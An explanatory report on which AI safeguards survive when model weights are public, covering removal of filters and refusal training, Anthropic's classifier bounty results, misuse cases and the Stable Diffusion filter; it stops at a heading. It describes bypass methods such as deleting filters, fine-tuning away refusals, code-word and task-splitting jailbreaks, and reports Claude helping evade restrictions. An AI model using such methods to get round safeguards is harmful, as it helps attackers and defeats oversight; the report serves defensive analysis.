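# Jailbreak Defences and Open-Weight Models: Which Safeguards Survive When Anyone Can Download the Model

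## Where a model's safeguards sit and who can change them

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that a provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Developers of both kinds use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with weapons, computer break-ins and other harm. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give such help despite its safeguards.

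A safeguard can be part of the weights, part of the program that runs them, or part of a server between the model and its users. Someone who downloads a model gets the weights, chooses the program and bypasses the server. A safeguard's strength therefore depends on who holds the weights, who runs the code and who sees the traffic.

### What a download contains

To generate text with a language model, a program turns the user's prompt into numbers and combines them with the model's weights to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The weights stay fixed throughout. The developer sets them beforehand, during training, by running a vast amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions.

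A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights, and it is small compared with the effort of training the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company published in August 2025. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Its 116.8 billion weights fit in a 60.8-gibibyte file, about the size of a big video game, and the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

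The checkpoint needs inference code to run. This is the program that loads the weights and produces output, and developers often add checks to it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to improve a model's drafting, and a hospital might use it to get better medical notes. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did because it starts from weights that already work.

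### From prompt to reply

The earliest safeguard against a request such as how to produce a toxin is the developer's choice of training data, made months before anyone asks. OpenAI, for example, filtered the training data of gpt-oss to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. If the filter worked well, the model can provide less of that information.

The inference code may first pass the prompt to a classifier, a separate model or component that judges whether an input or output is harmful. If the classifier lets the prompt through, the model uses its weights to generate a reply. Refusal training has usually adjusted those weights so that the most likely reply to a harmful prompt is a refusal, although the underlying knowledge is still there. A classifier may then check the reply before the user sees it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explains that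 the same classifier that passes a prompt as safe can catch the problem when given both the prompt and the reply.

On a hosted service, all of this happens on the provider's machines. The provider can end a reply when a check is triggered, as Anthropic does with Claude, and the user cannot turn that off. It can also keep logs, search them later for patterns that no single request would reveal, and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other things that whoever runs a model can monitor, including the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer.

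| Where the safeguard sits | Example | Who can change it on a hosted model | Who can change it on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts on dangerous pathogens | The developer, by training again | The holder cannot undo the omission, but can supply the missing material |
| Weights | Refusal training | The developer, and users to some extent if the provider offers fine-tuning | The holder |
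| Inference code | A classifier that reads prompts and replies | The provider | The holder |
| Provider's server | Ending a reply when a check fires | The provider | Nobody: it is absent unless the holder builds a service |
| Account review | Logs, identity checks, closed accounts | The provider | Nobody: it is absent unless the holder builds a service |

The same classifier can appear in both the inference-code row and the server row. Its code may be identical in both, but the rows differ in whose machine runs it.

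*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, takes a different approach but reaches a similar ordering. It sorts safeguards by how much control over the deployment each one requires. Limiting what a model can do requires the least, because it is finished before release. Training the model to refuse comes next. Filters and monitors require someone to run them, and rules about who may use the model require a way to restrict access, which a public download does not have.

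Developers who publish weights can therefore add lasting safeguards only in the top two rows, and their documents suggest they have used those two options unevenly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep a safeguard working after someone alters the weights. Developers may do more than they report. Several, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, also publish classifiers to go with their models, which are useful to anyone willing to run them.

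### Changing the input and changing the model

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, without changing its weights. The user might reword the request, translate it or break it into innocent-looking pieces. Both hosted and downloaded models are vulnerable. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them, and attackers then look for new ones. Safeguards have improved, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past them about half the time, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

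Tampering changes a model's weights or the internal states it computes while producing a reply. Casper and colleagues use the word for what people do to a model after release, which is the sense that matters for open weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for secret interference during development. A jailbreak has to get past the running safeguards each time someone uses it, while tampering only has to succeed once, after which the altered checkpoint can be shared with people who have no technical skill. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

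Tampering does not always require a download, because some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used such services. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore slightly oversimplify when they treat changes to weights and internal states as threats to open-weight models only. But a provider of online fine-tuning sees the training examples and can reject them or delete the resulting model, while nobody has that control over a downloaded checkpoint.

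Having the weights also makes it easier to find jailbreaks. Some automated methods need direct access to a model's internals, and a person with a private copy can test attacks for as long as they like without anyone else logging the attempts. The jailbreaks they find may also work on unmodified copies running elsewhere, and sometimes on similar closed models.

### Why the holder can skip a check

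The basic argument against relying on safeguards in downloaded models is that a check, however good, has an effect only if it runs. On a hosted model, the provider's machine runs the check, and users can reach the weights only through that machine. On a downloaded model, the holder decides which program loads the checkpoint. The developer may have supplied a program with a built-in classifier, but nothing in the weights requires that program, and other programs can read the same file. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) noted that anyone with the right technical background can write new inference code, or edit the existing code, and run the model without its safety filters.

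Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without an external filter, so the filter constrains only users who lack that control. Even a classifier that catches 99.9% of harmful requests offers no protection when it isn't running. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" for people with the weights to disable, and therefore leave them off their list of technical safeguards with distinct value for open-weight models.

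Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove because they are not a separate step that the holder can delete, but the holder can still change the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, a person can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can hope only to make this burdensome. Undoing them is often cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that even safeguards that withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps may last only minutes against an attacker who spends tens of dollars on computing. Getting suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle than the computing, though nobody yet knows how much bigger. Benchmarks such as TamperBench measure how well refusal training withstands this kind of tampering.

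If the training data left out a topic, the model has no hidden knowledge of it for the holder to uncover. The holder has to supply that knowledge, either by fine-tuning the model or by putting a textbook in the prompt.

People who disagree about whether developers should publish weights mostly agree that the safeguards built into an open-weight model can be removed. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, described guardrails as "probably removable for all open-weight models" and the consequences of release as potentially catastrophic. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting access to models but accepts that fine-tuning can remove built-in guardrails with minimal computing resources. The two sides disagree about how much more harm people could do with an unguarded model than without one, and about what the world would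 lose if only a few companies held capable models.

### Recall, repair and oversight

Casper and colleagues name three other differences between hosted and downloaded models, and these would remain even if someone invented a safeguard that was very hard to remove.

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking a model off the main sites slows its spread and puts a real obstacle in front of casual users, but anybody who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

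The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. When researchers find a new jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider can update a classifier for every user within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Honest operators may eventually do so, but anyone who values the flaw will keep the old file. This makes the decision to publish unusually demanding, because the developer has to judge the model against methods of attack that do not exist yet. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access once the weights are out.

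The last difference is that no one can monitor all the copies centrally. A hosted provider can ask customers who they are, notice that one account is sending an odd series of chemistry questions, and enforce its terms of use. When people self-host a model, which means running it on machines they control, the developer can't see what they do with it. Many people self-host for this reason, including hospitals that keep patient records on their own computers. It is hard to see how a developer could monitor criminals who self-host without also being able to monitor these hospitals.

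A closed model can also lose these protections if someone steals its weights, because the thief can then do whatever anyone else holding the weights could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Some developers choose to release the weights of a model that was previously closed, as GLM-5.3's developer did when it offered the model first on a server and then as a download.

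### Three threat situations

Whether an open-weight model's safeguards work depends on who is attacking and what they control.

It is close to true of a hostile holder, someone who has the checkpoint and wants harmful help from it. This person skips the external checks and does whatever work is needed to change the weights. Safeguards in the weights can still make that work harder, and training data that barely covers the harmful subject can leave the holder with less to recover, but nothing else in the table applies.

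An honest company can still protect an open-weight model against hostile users if it runs the model on its own servers and offers it to the public as a chatbot. Although anyone can download the weights, the chatbot's users can reach the company's copy only through prompts. They can try to jailbreak it but cannot turn off its classifier, and the company can stop replies, keep logs and ban people just as the provider of a closed model would. OpenAI says in its model card that such operators may need to add safeguards to match the protection built into its hosted products.

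Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 with rather weak refusals, using 100 harmful requests. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place. With no protection, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 74% of the time. A guard classifier that read both prompts and replies cut this to 3%. A method that compares the model's answers to several scrambled copies of a prompt cut it only to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no detectable difference in the experiment.

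The share of prompts that got past the classifier rose from 3% to 19% when a second model rewrote them, even with one thirtieth of the search budget. Stacking every safeguard also hurt ordinary users, with a measured false-refusal rate of 83%. These figures come from an old, small model, and a newer one would give different results. Still, a safeguard substantially cut harmful replies on a model anyone can download, because the attackers could not switch it off.

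A user whom the company blocks can download the same model and become a hostile holder, so the company's classifier does not make the capability unavailable. It does protect the company's service, along with any private data or tools the company has connected to the model, and it stops people who lack the hardware, skill or determination to run the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* similarly says that removable filters help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that they give other developers something to build into products.

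The last case is an honest operator who weakens the safeguards by accident. For example, a company might fine-tune its chatbot on a few thousand harmless customer-service exchanges. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and nothing in that process specifically preserves the old refusals, so the model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues describe how the company may then use the altered model in its public service or publish it for others, giving hostile users a model that is easier to attack than the one the original developer tested.

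Here the operator can mostly prevent the loss of safeguards by being careful. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties do not transfer automatically to modified versions, and proposes a checklist under which whoever changes a model compares it with its predecessor and tests for lost safeguards. A separate classifier also helps, because fine-tuning the chatbot does not change the classifier's weights. This operator has good reason to keep the classifier running, whereas a hostile holder would delete it.

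## Claude on Anthropic's servers: stopping replies, keeping logs and closing accounts

Because Claude runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, Anthropic can use every kind of safeguard in the earlier table. The best documented safeguard is a set of classifiers designed to detect assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has described two generations of them in detail and has offered hundreds of people money to get past them.

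### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would not help this person much, but one that works on nearly all of them has much the same effect as removing the safeguards.

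The classifiers start from a constitution, a list in ordinary English of what the model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, but allows explanations of school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed topics essential because it keeps the classifiers from blocking too many harmless requests.

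Language models then turn these rules into training examples. A model without refusal training writes questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords the examples and inserts them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same request in different forms. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors as a sample of ordinary use. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without first collecting thousands of real attempts to build a weapon.

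### Ending a reply partway through

The first generation used two classifiers, both of them language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned for the job. The input classifier reads the prompt before Claude answers. The output classifier reads the reply while Claude is producing it. After each token, the word or word fragment that a model adds at each step, it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful:

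p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

Here y = 1 means the complete reply is harmful, and t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far. If the probability passes a threshold, the server ends the reply. The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen.

Each training example has a single label for the whole reply, and the classifier learns to predict that label from the text up to each position. At first, training counts the score at each position separately. It then shifts gradually towards the highest score so far, because on the server a single score above the threshold ends the reply and a lower score later cannot restart it.

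A check of this kind can still stop a reply too late. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, cut each blocked reply where the output classifier would have stopped it, and had a language model judge whether the text before the cut was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, in addition to the 3.3% that the system missed altogether. During one test, a bug in the surrounding software also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and what looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this bug.

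### What the first tests showed

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. The paper's headline figure is a more cautious 3,000 because the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of the 113 reports the participants submitted showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it very hard for Anthropic to sell in that form.

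The researchers reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see which safeguard mattered most. Against a model with no safeguards, only 16% succeeded, probably because many participants had reworded the questions into something milder. With refusal training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Nearly all the protection in this test therefore came from the classifiers, which someone running a downloaded model could leave out.

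Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial protection would hinder a long project. They assumed that making a weapon takes 50 steps and that a novice with an unguarded model gets each one right 95% of the time. With the classifiers running, they assumed that the novice gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, and that half the detail lowers the chance of completing a step to 50%. They estimated that this cuts the chance of finishing all 50 steps about 100,000-fold. They treated the steps as independent and ignored the possibility of asking again after a mistake, so the true reduction could be far smaller.

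The researchers then built a second system that was cheap enough to use. It covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it on automated attacks. Refusal training alone let 86% of these attacks through. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

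People had attacked a system that was too strict to sell, but they had not yet attacked the practical one, which had faced only attacks written in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later paid people to attack a first-generation system with a much lower refusal rate. In 695,000 queries, the attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got it to answer all eight. They took an average of 27 hours each to find.

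### Reading the question and answer together

Many of these attacks exploited having one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the reply. If the prompt sets up "food flavourings" as code for something else, the reply looks like cooking advice to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. Other attackers scattered a forbidden request through a long, otherwise harmless document.

These disguises also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggested to them that people could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

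Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It roughly halved the rate at which attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities, to 2 in 226,000 queries, but cost 50% more to run than the original pair.

They then cut the cost by adding a cheaper first check. While Claude calculates each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

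p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W and b are the parameters the probe learned in training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The server has already calculated the activations to write the reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' worked example for one of Google's models, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe.

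In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some extra computing but don't cause refusals.

Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computing. Attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past it. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

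The savings are much clearer than the gain in security. An intermediate version, which used a small classifier instead of the probe, had 0.00878 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, so finding one is weak evidence of which version is stronger. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

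### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic extended this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival model). Distillation can transfer some of a closed model's abilities to an open-weight model without anyone stealing its weights.

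The classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders attacked them for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic does not expect to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, but it wants any that remain to be slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them before they do so on a large scale. It needs records to catch them.

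### What the records show

A classifier checks a single conversation, but logs let staff compare weeks of conversations across many accounts. They can then notice that several accounts belong to the same person, or that a series of routine programming tasks together amount to a break-in. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that does this work using automatic detection, tips from partners and public information. The team bans the accounts it identifies and shares what it learns with the people who build the safeguards.

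Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to break into computer networks. It had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate alone, such as scanning a network or trying a password. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

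Claude's refusal training did not stop the attack, which went on long enough to trigger detection, with thousands of requests at its peak and several operations per second. By then the group had broken into a handful of the targets, stolen login details and copied private data. It also seems to have passed its access on to other teams, which closing a Claude account could not undo. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. Its report gives no start date, so the public does not know how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers afterwards.

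Anthropic made a similar fix the next year, after a June 2026 report from Amazon described a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, the Free Press Journal reported, and had it ready when Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1. Logs also help Anthropic check whether anyone used a flaw before it was fixed. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that others had obtained dangerous material, according to SecurityWeek.

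On June 12 a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody that day.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If the provider closes an account after five attempts, its user has a 4.9% chance of success. With 20 such accounts, the same user gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance. Somebody who can make 500 attempts unobserved is almost certain to succeed. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a classifier that is ten times better.

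| Situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success if each attempt succeeds 1% of the time | The same if each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, closed after five attempts | 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Twenty such accounts | 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| Nobody watching | 500 | 99.3% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work, but a hundred versions of one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. The provider can also learn from attempts. It can notice when twenty new accounts send similar prompts, and after a jailbreak succeeds, it can retrain the classifier to block it.

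Even so, the table shows why identity checks matter. Closing an account limits a person to five attempts only if that person cannot easily open another. Requiring a phone number, a payment card or proof of employment makes each new account slower and more expensive to open. Anthropic says it also charges for some blocked requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These include requests that its biology classifiers stop before Claude has replied.

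The bounty programmes tested the classifiers largely without this extra protection. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so a few blocks did not end anyone's access. A real attacker would find it harder to jailbreak a service that closes accounts promptly than the participants did.

Self-hosting removes the limit, so someone with a private copy falls in the last row of the table. With no classifier running, each attempt would probably also have more than a 1% chance of success.

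### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how well account closure works against people with time and money. It describes five cases in which scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm and reports no outbreak or injury, but the concern is the help they received before it stepped in.

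The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, and the alert led staff to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a service that kept no record of what they wrote. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

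The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya team's later research papers.

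In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks before Anthropic discovered the work. The classifiers on newer models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two older and weaker ones. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers partly succeeded, because they kept the best models out of the project even though the researcher could still use the service.

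The third case moved much faster. A reseller was using a single account to serve more than a dozen customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. An investigation that started the next day could prevent a repeat, but the customer would already have the document.

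The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, which researchers also use to develop painkillers and other medicines. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. One researcher had Claude keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic closed both researchers' accounts in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions.

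Checking the name on an account is not enough. Anthropic could see one customer, the reseller, but a dozen other people were asking the questions. In another case from the same report, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and checking the rightful owner's identity would not have stopped them. Anthropic concludes that it cannot safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities without retaining some data and having evidence of who the user is and where they work.

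### The costs and gaps of server safeguards

False alarms are the most visible drawback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, deliberately letting through only those that looked very clearly safe. In August the company rewrote the constitution, retrained the classifier and reduced the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it was of little use to professional biologists. Cybersecurity has the same problem because people repairing a break-in often need the help that an intruder would want, as Hugging Face found while investigating a breach of its own systems.

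Better training can reduce these errors, but a classifier cannot infer a scientist's intentions from a well-written question about a toxin. Whether the request is acceptable may depend on which laboratory sent it, so Anthropic is turning to trusted access.

Logging reduces privacy. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for all traffic, even from business customers and those who reach the model through another company. It promises to use the data only for safety, to record every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have exposed its secret questions. A hospital might have stronger reasons to refuse. However, the chikungunya platform shows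 what people can do with a service that keeps no records.

Logs are also less useful for spotting misuse when people spread out their requests. An Iranian operator used free accounts under 16 single-person organisations to build spying software. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the operator split the work into ordinary web-development tasks over many short sessions. People who divide tasks among several companies' models are even harder to spot because each company has only part of the record, so Anthropic shares some of its findings with other developers.

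These measures work only when the harmful work passes through Anthropic's servers, so they would not survive a theft of Claude's weights. Customers can also take what they have made with Claude and carry on elsewhere. Anthropic found that someone, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local models on the agency's premises.

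## Stable Diffusion's image filter: a safeguard shipped as code

Anthropic runs its classifiers on servers that its users cannot alter. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and put a filter for explicit pictures in the inference code. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, this filter ran on the user's own computer, where the user could disable it.

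Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August and opened the model to everyone 12 days later. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) traced the filter to a code change made three days before the public release. The filter had no documentation, so they worked out what it did by reading the code.

### How the filter judged a picture

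The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions, so the vector for a picture is usually close to the vector for words that describe it. Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP to turn 17 words or phrases for forbidden content into vectors and stored them.

Once Stable Diffusion had finished a picture, CLIP converted it into a vector x. The program then calculated the cosine similarity between x and each stored vector c:

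similarity(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter replaced a picture with a black rectangle if its similarity to any of the 17 concepts exceeded that concept's threshold.

The program also held three "special care" vectors. If a picture was close to one of these, the program lowered the other 17 thresholds but did not block the picture for that reason alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for nudity is 0.20 and a picture scores 0.19. The picture would normally pass, but if it also resembled a special care concept, the threshold might drop to 0.18 and the program would block it.

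The developers had published the vectors without the phrases they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts described children. The filter therefore did not screen for violence or gore, even in pictures of children, because matching a special care concept only lowered the threshold for sexual content.

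The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it withheld 8 of 15 results. It withheld none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP placed pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts, which would have been hard to predict from the code.

The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. The secrecy mostly hurt honest people. Someone building a drawing app for schools, for example, could not tell that the filter ignored violence, and so had no reason to add a second filter. Rando and colleagues recommended that developers document their safeguards and keep a public list of known failures, as software companies do for security flaws.

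### What the filter could not do

Neither better documentation nor a better filter would have stopped a hostile user who had the model. Stable Diffusion finishes each picture before the filter checks it, so the model works the same way without the filter. Adding violence to the filter's list of concepts would have helped the school app, but it would not have affected anyone who had removed the filter.

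Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive material from the training data would probably prevent more harm than any output filter. This would only partly protect image models, because people can train them further on new pictures.

Some people have done this to produce sexual images of children. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. The most recent detailed account is *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed. It describes altered models trained on photographs of real victims. In December 2025 the charity's analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, some made to reproduce the likeness of identified children.

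The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts put 65% of those videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos they saw.

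The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the count of videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. The totals cover every kind of AI tool, so they do not show how much of the material came from open models, let alone from Stable Diffusion. They also leave out material that people make and keep on their own machines. AI-generated material is still a small part of all the abuse imagery that the charity deals with.

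The Internet Watch Foundation found that offenders still prefer open-source systems, which run on their own machines without moderation. Members of some dark-web forums warn one another that cloud services might keep records and identify them, and some forums ban people who use these services to make abuse imagery. Logging therefore seems to deter this group from using hosted models, but it may not reduce the total amount of abuse imagery much, since they can use open-source models that keep no logs.

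The British government has no way to switch a filter back on in a private copy, so it has turned to criminal law. A bill before Parliament in March 2026 would criminalise making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child abuse material. The government also planned to let bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test models, which could reveal a problem before a developer publishes the weights.

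### Filters for people who want them

Most organisations that download a model do not want to misuse it, but they need a way to stop their users from misusing it. They can download a filter with the model and run both on their own server, where users cannot switch the filter off.

Meta's Llama Guard is a family of open-weight classifiers that check for harmful content. The operator's program sends the classifier a user's prompt, either alone or with the model's reply. The classifier labels the content safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the categories of harm it falls under, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. The operator's program then decides whether to show the reply, withhold it or send it to a person for review.

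OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy written by the operator and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for new or subtle kinds of harm, and for operators who lack enough examples to train their own classifier. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for services that teenagers use, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

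ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, welcomed the release partly because nobody can withdraw it. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a permanent shared resource. A small company can build its safeguards on the filter without worrying that the supplier will discontinue it, although being unable to recall a download is a serious problem when the model is dangerous.

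### How often the filters are right

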